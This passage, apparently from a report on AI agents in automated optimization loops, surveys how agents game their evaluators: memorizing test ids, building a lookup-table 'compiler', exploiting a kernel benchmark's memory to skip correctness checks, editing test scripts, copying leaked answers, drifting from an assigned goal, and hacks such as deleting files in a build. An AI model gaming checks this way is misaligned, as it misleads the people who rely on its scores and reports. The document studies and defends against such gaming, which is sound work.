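The team made all four changes together, so it's unclear which of them stopped the memorizing. Removing the expected ids took away the information Codex had used, and the held-out test gave an agent that knew about it no reason to memorize. The team writes in the paper's conclusion that memorization "vanishes with one paragraph of disclosure", but they didn't test disclosure separately. To do that, they could keep the other three changes in every run and tell the agent about the held-out test in only half of the runs.

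Three runs per agent can show that a behavior occurs, but not how often. If the two agents were equal, all three Codex runs would beat all three Claude Code runs by chance one time in 20. The special cases in the code are much stronger evidence, because anyone can read them. Codex's held-out advantage, 0.085 to Claude Code's 0.121, is weaker evidence. Claude Code's best run beat two of Codex's three, and chance alone would favor Codex at least this strongly one time in five. Six runs on one task also don't establish that Codex generally memorizes and Claude Code doesn't.

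The best program from the second study now runs in the company's product, with an automatic fallback to the hand-built software it replaced. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe it as about ten times better than the old software, with a held-out score of 0.079 against 0.760 (lower is better). But 0.5 of the old software's score came from one recording it failed to reject. On detection and splitting, the new program's error was 0.079 and the old software's was 0.26, a roughly threefold improvement. The team also chose the winner by its held-out score, which makes that score slightly optimistic.

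### Leaks between runs and five design rules

The fourth change was to isolate the runs, after several leaks. One Codex run worked in a folder that shared its git history with other runs, and used that history to read old logs and an unfinished Claude Code solution. Claude Code twice saved advice for future runs in its long-term memory. No later run received the advice, but only because the team never reused a folder path. The team discarded the contaminated runs of the second study and repeated them.

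Leaked answers can inflate a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found earlier evaluation results in their workspace and copied the expected answers, scoring 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases. The same instructions scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools.

Askarbekuly and colleagues draw five rules from their experience:

1. Score the final program on held-out data that the loop never touches, and report the difference from the loop's own score.
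2. Show the agent its inputs and predictions after a failure, but never the correct answers.
3. Give every run a fresh copy of the repository, with no shared history, old logs or test data on disk. An instruction not to look is not enough.
4. Check the agent's own memory and configuration for information carried over from other runs.
5. Report each component of the score separately, and write down predictions before seeing the results.

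In Karpathy's public loop, the agent can edit the line that calls the evaluator. A safer harness copies only the permitted files into a clean environment, runs its own copy of the evaluator on them and returns the score.

### Speedups that depend on a weak benchmark

Loops that optimize for speed can also cheat by doing less work. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented a Sakana AI system that writes GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. The paper reported that the system matched or beat the standard PyTorch code on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks and speedups of more than 50x on a few.

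Sakana soon apologized. In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company explained that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and in some cases avoided the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark that Sakana used, describes a trick of this kind, in which a kernel does nothing and the evaluator reads its output from reused memory.

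In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues reported a new run of a revised system on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they considered flawed. These are averages from a different run, so they do not directly correct the earlier median of 1.52.

Cheating explains only part of the fall to 1.49. Lange and colleagues also excluded close to half of the tasks, most of them because the original code was inefficient. On one such task, a kernel was 51 times as fast as PyTorch because it multiplied each row of a matrix by a single number, while the original multiplied two full matrices. That is sound engineering, but the speedup mostly reflects a poor baseline. On another, the last steps of the calculation always gave the same result, so a kernel could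 output a constant and appear 124 times as fast. The answer was correct, but the kernel would be useless for the calculation the task was supposed to represent.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) independently retested the kernels that Sakana had released for the simplest tasks. The median kernel ran at 0.82 times PyTorch's speed, compared with the 1.13 times that Sakana had reported. The number of tasks on which the kernels at least matched PyTorch fell from 63 to 22. Different test scripts may explain part of the drop. When the researchers repaired the evaluation and ran Sakana's method again, the median was 1.10 times PyTorch's speed, so the method can produce faster kernels.

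Caching often produces borderline cases of gaming. Suppose a team asks for a faster pricing function and states that every call must use the current price list. The agent stores each result and returns it when the same request arrives again. This is a standard technique, and the gain could be large on a benchmark that repeats requests. But it breaks the stated constraint, and a customer could see yesterday's price. The benchmark won't detect this unless it changes the price list between two identical requests. The team may decide that slightly old prices are acceptable, but the agent should not make that decision for them.

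### An overnight run that left its assignment

Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026) describes a loop that went wrong without inflating its assigned score. The chip company wanted to run a very large language model on consumer GPUs. The model contains many specialized parts, called experts, and uses only some of them for each piece of text. Cerebras asked agents running GPT-5.4 and other OpenAI models to find a way to swap experts in and out so that the model needed only 20% of its usual memory.

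Instead, the agent began investigating how few experts the model needs to keep at least 95% of its accuracy. It tested this by disabling experts while leaving them in memory, so the experiments saved no memory. It found that about 37% of the experts were enough, which had some value. But notes on the side project filled the repository and made later iterations drift further from the original task, and Cerebras lost 12 hours of computing.

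Cerebras corrected the drift by removing the distracting material, giving each experiment its own folder, checking results more often and restating the goal. It had seen no such drift in a separate trial on Karpathy's task, where it started a new agent session for every experiment and set a strict rule for which changes to keep. Cerebras concludes that the environment matters more than the choice of model. This is plausible, but the two trials had very different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the environment.

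Unlike a held-out test, checking every few hours whether the current experiments still measured the assigned goal would have caught this problem early. Amazon's agent had the opposite problem: it pursued the assigned metric too literally, raising its coherence score with clusters that each contained a single book.

### What SpecBench and EvilGenie found

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure how far visible tests overstate the quality of a program. In May 2026 they published 30 tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a specification and tests of individual features. Held-out tests then combine those features without adding any requirements, and the benchmark measures

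gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex produced the most blatant case of gaming when asked to build a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

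Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote each feature separately and the features failed in combination. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its code for grouping results couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. The gap between visible and held-out scores reflects a lot of ordinary bad programming, so it is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat. It still matters to anyone who relies on visible tests, particularly on large projects. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

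Keeping the best-scoring version, as an autoresearch loop does, did not affect the gap consistently. Of the three search strategies, it produced the largest gap for Codex, but tree search produced the largest gap for OpenCode, an open-source agent. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points with all three.

More visible tests did not reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9 points, equivalent to about one of the task's 11 held-out tests, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points.

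The kind of held-out test also matters. Zhao and colleagues used a suite of more than 900 test programs to test a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, it did not reject an invalid program, because its original test suite contained only valid ones. A held-out test that only set aside some of the usual cases would have missed these failures.

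*SpecBench* also includes an earlier study of longer searches, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. Agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, and the researchers then measured whether training a whole model became faster. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a faster kernel was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. The researchers count every case of a faster kernel without faster training as gaming, which is too broad, because a kernel that takes up little of the training time can become much faster without noticeably speeding up training.

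*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measures deliberate cheating more directly. Agents had ten minutes for each of 154 hard programming-contest problems, and had access to files containing the tests and their answers. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex with GPT-5 wrote answers into its code once, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so three times. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did so but changed the test script once.

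The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On these, the three agents wrote in answers four, three and two times. Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the increase is clearly due to some tests being almost impossible to pass honestly. Before starting a loop, a team should check that its evaluator accepts every correct answer.

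Gabor and colleagues also compared ways of detecting cheating. Held-out tests missed three solutions by Claude Code that relied on unsound shortcuts but passed every test, and flagged four honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case. GPT-5, used to judge the code, caught every known case on the sound problems and raised one false alarm, but there were only 12 known cases in total. People mainly reviewed solutions that at least one method had flagged, so cheating that every method missed would not be counted.

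Hacks are probably harder to detect in a long research run than in a short contest program. Li, Jin and colleagues reported in *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) that current agents were not good enough at locating hacks in autoresearch work. An AI judge is a useful extra check, but its approval is weak evidence that a run is free of hacks.

### Instructions reduce gaming only a little

Telling agents not to cheat is easy, but it has had little effect in trials. In August 2026, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues) gave seven agents prediction tasks containing optional shortcuts. In one task, the same entities, such as users, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could predict a user's result by averaging that user's earlier results, but this failed on a held-out test with only new users.

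Across all tasks, AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as gaming. The rate was 60.2% with basic instructions and 54.0% with instructions that warned against such shortcuts. The rate with the warning is more informative, because an agent without one might reasonably assume that the finished model would serve the same users. The warning's effect varied by model. It cut GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

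Asking agents to review their own work is no more dependable. Prasad and colleagues had agents judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, and the gaming rate was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it. In the earlier study included in *SpecBench*, a review after each improvement cut the rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

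Changes to the software around a model may reduce gaming more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a separate loop that repeatedly rewrote the software around an agent. The agent's gaming rate on 38 kernel tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although the loop had not selected for honesty. The researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible, so other teams don't yet know what to copy.

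### How to audit a finished run

Held-out tests and isolated runs prevent many problems, but a team should still audit the final program before trusting its score. The procedure below starts with the checks that need the least judgment.

1. Confirm that the evaluator and its data are unchanged, for example by comparing checksums. Copy only the final source files into a clean environment and measure them again. Leave behind the git history, caches, logs and the agent's memory. If the score collapses, the program probably relied on something outside its own code.

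2. Score the original and final versions on held-out cases, and report each component separately. Include combinations of features, invalid inputs and unfamiliar input sizes. Lange and colleagues found that some of their kernels lost their advantage on sizes the loop had not used. If the team uses the results to revise the program, it needs new held-out cases for the next audit.

3. Search the code for the test answers. A script can take every id and expected output from the test data and look for it in the source files. A person can then decide which matches are legitimate. Askarbekuly and colleagues used a simpler script, which counted the different six-digit strings in each final program, because every verse id has six digits.

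4. Change an input so that the correct answer changes, and check that the program's output changes too. For software that might cache results, change the underlying data between two identical requests.

5. Work out whether the score is possible. If a routine must move 3 gigabytes of data and the GPU's memory can move 3 terabytes per second, it can't finish in less than a millisecond. A score better than the answer key's is another warning, as is a sudden jump that appears on only one benchmark. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how a model in training at the AI company Poolside gained 20% over a weekend on one coding benchmark but not on others. The test environments contained git histories from which it could obtain the answers.

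6. Read the changes that produced the largest gains, and compare the last few experiments with the original assignment. The large gains are where gaming matters most, and the last experiments show whether the agent has drifted.

7. Ask a second agent, with no access to the first one's conversation, to repeat the measurement and look for tricks in the code. Somov (2026), in *Auto-Optim*, describes such a check at the video company HeyGen. The loop had cut the time to decode a video from 14.47 seconds to 4.79. A second agent measured 4.758 seconds and found no stored outputs or special treatment of the test input. A person should still read the most important changes, given how poorly agents locate hacks in longer work.

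If the audit finds gaming, returning to the last clean version is safer than deleting the offending lines, because later changes may depend on those lines. Once the team has repaired the evaluator, it can resume the loop from that version, then retest the later changes one at a time and keep those that still help.

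## Speeding up existing code: five cases

Speed is the easiest goal to give a loop on ordinary software, because a timer can serve as the evaluator and the project's own tests can check that the code still works. In five cases from 2026, agents worked on software ranging from a template engine to a solver for graph problems, with reported gains from 5% to more than twentyfold. Most of these gains look smaller when examined closely, although several of the changes behind them are clearly good engineering.

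### Liquid, a template engine

Shopify's online stores use Liquid, an open-source Ruby program, to turn templates into web pages. Tobias Lütke, who created Liquid in 2005, ran the coding agent Pi on it in an autoresearch loop in March 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Shopify/liquid* that about 120 experiments in two days led to a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) with 93 commits.

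The metric was the time to parse and render the benchmark's templates, and the project's 974 unit tests were the guard. The time fell by 53%, making Liquid 2.1 times as fast on those templates. Ruby also created 61% fewer objects, which saves time because it has to allocate and later reclaim memory for each one. The object count barely changes between runs of the same code, so noise can't explain a drop of that size.

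One change sped up the tokenizer, which separates a template's ordinary text from its instructions. The tokenizer had used StringScanner, a Ruby tool that moves through text looking for patterns. The agent replaced the pattern search with a search for a single byte, which was about 40% faster and cut parsing time by about 12%. Another change stopped the code from resetting the scanner before reading the name of each of 878 instructions. The new code reads each name directly from the bytes.

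StringScanner had itself been introduced as an optimization, and the release notes on Ecosyste.ms list a faster tokenizer built on it in version 5.6.1. In April, jg-rp (2026), in *Another template tokenizer implementation*, timed three tokenizers on a Mac. The one in version 5.12.0 took 376 microseconds, the one from Lütke's pull request took 219, and jg-rp's own took 196. This confirms that one of the loop's changes works on another person's machine, and shows that a faster tokenizer was possible. The timings used YJIT, which compiles frequently run Ruby code into machine code while the program runs. Without YJIT, the pull request's tokenizer was no faster than the one in version 5.6.0, which predates the switch to StringScanner.

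Lütke called the result "probably somewhat overfit" when he announced it, in a post that Shopify's engineering blog reproduces. He didn't explain why there, but one of the changes illustrates the risk. The agent stored the text forms of the whole numbers from 0 to 999 for reuse, which saves Ruby from creating 267 objects each time the benchmark renders. A page with few small numbers would gain almost nothing from this. The tokenizer changes should help most templates, but how much depends on the number of instructions in the template. Since the loop chose its changes using the same benchmark that produced the 53%, the natural test would be to render templates from stores outside the benchmark.

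The next release, version 5.12.0, came out on 18 March without the pull request, and its release notes don't mention the loop's work. In early April the main branch still had the slower parsing code, which a draft by cpakman (2026), in *Performance*, proposed to replace in three places. The draft used similar ideas but fell back on the old code for unusual input, and it cut the time by 11% and the number of objects by 15%. Several AI agents reviewed an earlier version and found three parsing errors, including one in how it handled hyphens, so such byte searches are easy to get subtly wrong.

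RubyGems' *liquid 5.13.0* (2026) shows another release on 29 June and lists its dependencies but not its changes. One dependency is strscan, the library that contains StringScanner, so Liquid had probably not dropped the scanner completely. It is unclear whether any of the loop's ideas shipped. The 53% is therefore a result for a proposed version of Liquid, and is weak evidence of how fast Shopify's stores became.

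### Polaris, a build that did its work twice

The tool behind the Liquid run, pi-autoresearch, grew out of a 19.1-second build of Polaris, Shopify's library of interface components. David Cortés, an engineer on the Polaris team, was tired of waiting 30 minutes for automated checks that then failed, and each of those check pipelines had to build Polaris.

Cortés writes on Shopify's blog that he first told an agent, in a single request, to reduce the build time by any means, including new libraries. The agent ran for a long time, and the result did not build. He then had Pi write an extension that runs autoresearch loops, and set the build time as the metric. Writing the extension took less than half an hour. Lütke later contributed 32 commits to it, adding support for several metrics and a fixed script that runs every experiment the same way.

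The loop found two kinds of waste. To prepare for the visual tests, the build produced a full set of finished component files and type declarations, and then a separate tool, Storybook, compiled everything again from the source. A conversion step also processed all 580 component files although only 105 needed it. An engineer could find both problems by reading the build's configuration, but few teams would schedule that work ahead of new features. Cortés thinks loops are most useful for such neglected chores.

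The build became 65% faster, but Cortés gives this figure before describing how he threw away the agent's hacks, which included deleting a lot of files. He gives no later figure, and the gain that remained may have been smaller. The loop checked only that the build finished, so a person had to catch the hacks. The 65% figure is also ambiguous, since the build would finish in 6.7 seconds if it took 65% less time but in 11.6 seconds if it ran at 1.65 times the speed. Even the larger saving is only about 12 seconds per build from a 30-minute wait, and Cortés went on to run loops on three other metrics to reduce the rest.

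The story is weak evidence that loops beat single requests, because repetition wasn't the only difference between the two attempts. The single request covered the whole wait and invited the agent to replace libraries, while in the loop the agent had one number to lower and a working build to return to. A fairer trial would give the single request the same timing command and the same total hours.

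### VieCut, a solver for minimum cuts

The best-documented case is a September 2026 trial that Bader, Chhabra and colleagues ran on their own program, VieCut, and reported in *Agentic Algorithm Engineering*. VieCut takes a network with weighted links and finds the set of links with the smallest total weight that, if removed, would split the network in two. Engineers use this set, called a minimum cut, to judge how reliably a network stays connected. The team had already tuned VieCut extensively by hand.

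The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, had to write down a falsifiable hypothesis before each experiment, in the form "changing X improves Y by roughly Z, because ...". For one change it later made, the hypothesis might have read, "Storing each link in 24 bytes instead of 40 will cut the running time by about 10%, because every round reads every link." If the result differs from the prediction in direction or size, the agent has to revise its understanding of where the program spends its time. The agent can also skip an experiment if the predicted gain is too small. The team didn't run a loop without this requirement, so its effect is unknown.

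The loop kept a change only if the geometric mean of the running times on 53 graphs fell, every run finished, and every graph gave the same minimum cut as before. A geometric mean gives a doubling of speed the same weight whether the graph was fast or slow to process. A person also read each of the 23 accepted changes. Model usage cost about $350 in total.

| | One thread | 32 threads |
|---|---|---|
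| Changes accepted | 11 of 16 | 12 of 28 |
| Speedup on all graphs | 3.44x | 21.49x |
| Speedup on 20 real web and social networks | 1.28x | 1.63x |
| Speedup on generated graphs | 6.26x | 127x |

The speedups at 32 threads leave out four generated graphs that the new program solved but the old one could not, even with a terabyte of memory and two hours for each.

The large gap between real and generated graphs comes from the number of rounds VieCut needs. In each round, it shrinks the graph by merging points that no smaller cut can separate. A few rounds are enough on most networks, because each round removes a constant fraction of the points. But on most of the generated graphs, a round merges only one pair, so the program needs thousands of rounds and repeats any wasted work in each one.

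The team also enlarged each family of generated graphs until VieCut took seconds to minutes, then kept the three slowest from each family. This is a sensible way to expose weaknesses, but it fills the benchmark with graphs that VieCut handled badly. The overall speedup depends heavily on the mix of 33 generated graphs and 20 real networks. If those counts were swapped, the same single-thread results would average 2.3x rather than 3.44x. For data that resembles the web and social networks, the speedup should be closer to 1.28x or 1.63x.

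The most valuable single-thread change was to the queue that decides which point to visit next. The queue had one compartment for every possible priority, up to the size of the minimum cut. One graph had only 8,000 points but a minimum cut of 160 million, so the compartments took up roughly 200 GiB of memory, and VieCut rebuilt them in every round. The agent changed VieCut to use a binary heap, whose size depends on the number of points, whenever the cut is large. The time on that graph fell from 215 seconds to 3.5, and the average speedup over all 53 graphs was 1.54x.

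Two other changes stopped the program from storing every intermediate graph. It needs those graphs only when a user asks which points lie on each side of the cut. Another change returned the answer immediately on small graphs, where a preliminary step had already found it exactly. The speedups from these three changes and the queue multiply to 2.6x, while those from the seven other changes in the single-thread session multiply to only 1.3x.

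At 32 threads, one change came closer to a new search strategy. The threads can share one list of visited points, which avoids repeated work, or keep separate lists, which may reveal more merges per round. Separate lists were about ten times faster on random graphs, but sharing was several times faster on real networks. The agent's version tries both in the first rounds and continues with the better one, for an average speedup of 1.18x.

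The loop timed each graph only once per experiment, so the smallest gains, around 1%, need some caution. If single timings vary independently by 5%, the standard error of the comparison over 53 graphs is also about 1%, so a 3% gain would be distinguishable from noise but a 1% gain would not. Averaging across graphs would not remove the effect of a slowdown that lasted a whole benchmark run. The team also acknowledges that the agent fitted its thresholds, such as the 10,000 points below which it treats a graph as small, on the same graphs that produced the reported speedups. Testing on held-out graphs might show that some thresholds are badly placed for other data, but it is unlikely to justify a 200 GiB queue for 8,000 points.

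### New Rust libraries in place of old ones

The programmer Max Woolf asked agents to write new libraries that run faster than established ones. In *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, Woolf (2026) reports speedups of 2 to 20 times, depending on the type of program. The first project was UMAP, an algorithm that turns data with hundreds of dimensions into a map on which similar items lie close together. It is slow on large datasets. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a version from scratch in Rust, a language that compiles to fast machine code, and later models continued optimizing it.

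Woolf required benchmarks of different sizes, up to 100,000 rows of 768 numbers, because a change that helps on small data can hurt on large data. The tool criterion timed repeated runs and tested whether each difference exceeded the noise. When Woolf told the agent to make the library as fast as possible, it adjusted a few settings and stopped. It did much better when Woolf told it to measure a baseline before changing anything, make every benchmark at least 1.2 times as fast, leave the benchmarks alone, and continue until it ran out of ideas. The agent kept going after reaching 1.2. The prompt also banned new "unsafe" code, which bypasses some of Rust's protections against memory errors.

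Requiring every benchmark to improve is stricter than the rule for VieCut, where an average can hide losses. At 32 threads, one change to VieCut made dense graphs about 5% slower, but the loop kept it because the average over all graphs improved.

The range of 2 to 20 needs careful reading because the speedup of newly written code can be measured against either the agent's own first draft or the library that people already use. The target of 1.2 is relative to the agent's own code. Four rounds that each reach it multiply to 2.1x, but if the first draft was three times slower than the established library, the result would still be slower than that library.

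A comparison with an established library also has to hold the quality of the output constant. UMAP produces an approximate map, and some settings make it run faster but lower the map's quality. When first asked for speed, the agent adjusted settings, and the revised prompt included no limit on how much worse the map could become. A fair test would run both libraries on the same data with the same number of processor cores, then check how well each map preserves each item's neighbors.

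Using Rust probably accounts for part of any gain over a Python library. Timing the new library against one of the earlier Rust versions of UMAP, such as umap-rs, separates the agent's contribution from the language's. New code also has an advantage over a loop on existing code because it doesn't have to support every option and input that the old library's users rely on.

### llama.cpp and a 15% gain inside the noise

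llama.cpp is a program for running language models on ordinary computers. In 2026 SkyPilot, a project for running jobs on cloud machines, had Claude Code try to speed it up on processors without a GPU. The loop ran more than 30 experiments on four rented machines in about three hours and kept five changes, at a cost of $29. The metric was the number of tokens per second, measured separately for reading a prompt and for generating text with a small model, TinyLlama. Correctness checks ran after each benchmark.

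The agent began with small changes to the arithmetic in the busiest code. The four that SkyPilot lists changed the speed by between −2.8% and +0.9%, all within the noise. The agent then worked out that faster arithmetic didn't help because the processor was waiting for data from memory. The processor has to read the whole model from memory to generate each token, and reading 606 MiB 49 times a second comes to about 30 GB per second, close to what the machine's memory can deliver.

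For the next round, the agent read research papers and studied related projects, then switched to changes that reduce the number of passes through memory. In one place, the program copied a list of numbers, went through it again to scale each one, and a third time to add a mask. The agent combined these steps so that the program handles each number once. Three of the other changes that were kept combined passes in the same way. The fifth divided a conversion step among the processor's cores differently for long and short inputs.

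SkyPilot then measured text generation five times before and after the changes, with an existing option called flash attention switched on:

| Processor | Before (tokens per second, mean ± standard deviation) | After | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (x86) | 41.37 ± 19.24 | 47.62 ± 0.59 | 15% |
| Graviton3 (ARM) | 94.07 ± 19.87 | 98.77 ± 2.59 | 5% |

The baselines are too noisy to support either gain. SkyPilot itself advises trusting a result only if its standard deviation is below 2% of the mean, and the Intel baseline's is 47%. With five runs, the standard error of that baseline is 19.24/√5, or 8.6 tokens per second, which exceeds the apparent gain of 6.3. On the ARM processor, the standard error is 8.9 and the gain is 4.7.

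Four Intel runs at about 50 tokens per second and one at about 7 would produce the reported baseline mean and spread. Whatever the individual results were, five runs with that mean and spread must include at least one at almost 50 or more, while no run of the modified program can have exceeded 49. At least one run of the old program was therefore faster than every run of the new one. SkyPilot suggests that the changes made the speed steadier by using the processor's cache better. But it had also seen the speed vary by up to 30% because of other customers' programs on the same hardware, and one or two badly disturbed baseline runs are a simpler explanation.

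A gain of 15% is also hard to reconcile with SkyPilot's estimate that matrix multiplication takes about 95% of the running time. The five changes didn't affect matrix multiplication, so even if they had eliminated everything else, the program would have been only about 5% faster (1/0.95 ≈ 1.05). The share may differ somewhat with flash attention on, but probably not by enough to allow a 15% gain.

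The prompt-reading measurements are much steadier and show gains of 1.2% on the Intel processor and 1.9% on the ARM one. In a separate comparison without flash attention, three of the changes made prompt reading 2.5% faster. A gain of one or two percent on prompts is a reasonable estimate of what the loop achieved. SkyPilot warns readers not to rely on the exact percentages, but puts the 15% at the top of its post.

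Two of the agent's errors are useful warnings. Its benchmark script looked for a field that did not exist in the program's output and reported 14 tokens per second instead of 52, so several experiments ran against wrong baselines before anyone noticed. A person who knew the program would probably have questioned the 14 sooner. In the second error, one of the combined steps skipped storing an intermediate result even if another part of the model needed it. The agent found this only when it reviewed its changes after the experiments, and it fixed the error with a check that llama.cpp already had.

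SkyPilot concludes that agents find better optimizations when they read papers and competing code first. The reading did change what the agent tried. For example, the agent noticed that llama.cpp combined two steps in its GPU code but not in its CPU code. However, combining them in the CPU code too had no measurable effect by itself, and the only other kept change that SkyPilot credits to the reading was the flash-attention one behind the doubtful 15%. The experiment also had no comparison loop that continued without reading, so the later ideas could have come from the agent's discovery about memory.

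### Where the gains came from

| Case | Agent or model | Changes kept | Reported gain | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Pi | 93 commits from about 120 experiments | 53% less time | One benchmark, and no confirmed release |
| Polaris | Pi with Claude Opus | Not reported | 65% faster build | Includes hacks that the engineer removed |
| VieCut | Claude Opus 5 | 23 of 44 | 3.44x and 21.49x | 1.28x and 1.63x on real networks |
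| Rust libraries | Claude Opus 4.5 and later models | Not reported | 2x to 20x | New code, so the baseline matters a great deal |
| llama.cpp | Claude Code | 5 of more than 30 | 15% and 5% | Both gains lie within the noise |

The most convincing large gains came from removing waste. Polaris compiled the same components twice, and VieCut kept a history that nobody had requested. VieCut's oversized queue was also wasteful, but it wasn't a careless mistake, because the original design worked well on networks with small minimum cuts. The agent found the waste that appeared when the minimum cuts were larger. Such fixes are usually easy to explain to a reviewer, who can confirm that the program no longer does the unnecessary work.

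Much of the Liquid result came from dozens of small local changes that together roughly halved the running time. Such changes add up only in code that runs very often, and each one adds some code that people have to maintain. cpakman's more cautious draft added a net 147 lines for its 11% improvement. In llama.cpp, similar changes achieved little because the compiler was already making some of them and the slow part was elsewhere.

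None of the five cases clearly produced a new algorithm. Bader and colleagues state that their agent did not invent one. Its most ambitious changes chose between known methods or divided work better among threads, and the UMAP case rewrote an existing algorithm in a new language. Similarly, in *AlgoTune*, an earlier benchmark of 120 numerical tasks, an agent using models from 2025 averaged a speedup of 1.58x over reference programs, mostly through surface-level changes and without algorithmic innovations. Stronger models may well invent algorithms in such loops, but these five cases are not evidence that they do.

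Existing code often has enough waste that this doesn't matter. A team choosing where to run a loop can look at how recently anyone examined the code under its current conditions. A build script that has grown for years is a better candidate than a numerical routine that specialists have just tuned. Age alone is a poor guide, because the loop found many small savings in Liquid, which was 20 years old and had hundreds of contributors.

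### The attempts that nobody writes up

People tend to publish a loop's results when it succeeds, which makes success look more common than it is. SkyPilot mentions near the end of its post that it also tried Valkey/Redis, PostgreSQL, CPython and SQLite, and that the gains there were within the noise. If it tried only those four projects and llama.cpp, the headline came from one attempt in five. The main result for llama.cpp was also within the noise.

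Shopify's record has the same problem. Cortés cites an internal channel where employees share their successes, including unit tests that run 300 times faster and interface components that load 20% faster. Employees have no reason to post failures there, and the failed Polaris request is public only because a success followed it. The list therefore shows what is possible, but not how often a loop produces nothing.

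Selection also happens within a single report. Readers tend to notice the upper end of a range such as 2 to 20, and VieCut's 127x on generated graphs is much more likely to be quoted than its 1.63x on real networks. Bader and colleagues guard against this better than the others by reporting both figures in their summary and saying how many experiments they discarded. But they report only one program, so we can't tell from their trial how often the method would work on other solvers.

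Benchmarks with a fixed list of tasks, such as Accelerate Bench, avoid much of this bias because they count failures too. A company can measure its own results in a similar way by listing every program before running any loops, giving each the same budget, and reporting the median speedup with failures counted as 1.0. That median would be 1.0 for SkyPilot's five projects.

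## Reviewing and merging the changes

A finished run leaves a branch with every accepted change in the order the loop found it, such as the 93 commits behind the Liquid pull request. Someone then has to turn that branch into patches that colleagues can understand and maintain. The work goes best in this order:

1. Apply the run's final version to a fresh copy of the current main branch, clear all build caches and rebuild. Colleagues may have changed the main branch since the run began.
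2. Measure this build against the main branch with new runs and held-out cases.
3. Remove any hacks that the audit found. A change is suspect if nobody can justify it without mentioning the benchmark. Hacks have to go before the ablation, because if the program returns stored answers, removing a real optimization will appear to cost nothing.
4. Run the ablation, and remove changes that contribute too little.
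5. Compare the old and new versions' outputs on inputs that the tests don't cover.
6. Split what remains into patches with one idea each, and have a person review them.

Reviewers often find problems at the fifth step. *Merged, Not Measured*, a September 2026 study of 1,262 performance fixes by six coding agents, re-ran 30 fixes that maintainers had merged. Fourteen changed the program's behavior on untested inputs in ways that their descriptions did not mention. One replaced a linear search through a small data structure with a binary search that could miss keys inserted in descending order. The binary search was 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys, but 9% slower on the four keys in the pull request's own test.

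A test that comes with an optimization should fail on the old code. Otherwise, it can't detect whether a later change undoes the gain. The fix's tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and they passed in 17 of them. One test from another pull request allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken 0.041 milliseconds before the fix.

### A worked ablation

Suppose a loop has cut a page's average response time from 1,000 ms to 485 ms with three changes. Originally, parsing the page's template took 400 ms, rendering it took 500 ms, and everything else took 100 ms.

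- Change A caches parsed templates, so nine requests in ten skip parsing.
- Change B replaces the parser with one that is twice as fast.
- Change C compiles the parsed template into code that renders in 350 ms. Compiling takes 150 ms, but A's cache can store the result.

| Version | Average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 ms | |
| A only | 640 ms | 360 ms |
| B only | 800 ms | 200 ms |
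| C only | 1,000 ms | 0 ms |
| A and B | 620 ms | 380 ms |
| A and C | 505 ms | 495 ms |
| B and C | 800 ms | 200 ms |
| A, B and C | 485 ms | 515 ms |

The separate gains add up to 560 ms, but the three changes save only 515 ms together. A faster parser saves little time once the cache avoids most parsing, so A and B overlap. C is useless alone but valuable with A, because the cache avoids most of the compiling too. The run's log would also mislead a reviewer. If the loop had accepted B, then A, then C, the log would show savings of 200, 180 and 135 ms, respectively.

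To decide what to merge, the team needs to know how much slower the final version would be without each change. Removing A adds 315 ms, removing C adds 135 ms, and removing B adds only 20 ms. If a change must save at least 35 ms to be worth merging, the team should keep A and C and drop B. However, B saves 200 ms on the one request in ten that misses the cache, so a team with a limit on how long its slowest requests can take might keep it.

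Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 versions. Removing each change once takes only ten versions besides the full one, but this can fail when two changes do the same job. Removing either one costs nothing, so the results suggest dropping both, which would lose the whole gain. The solution is to remove one change at a time and measure again:

```
current = the final version, without hacks
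repeat:
    measure current, and current without each remaining change
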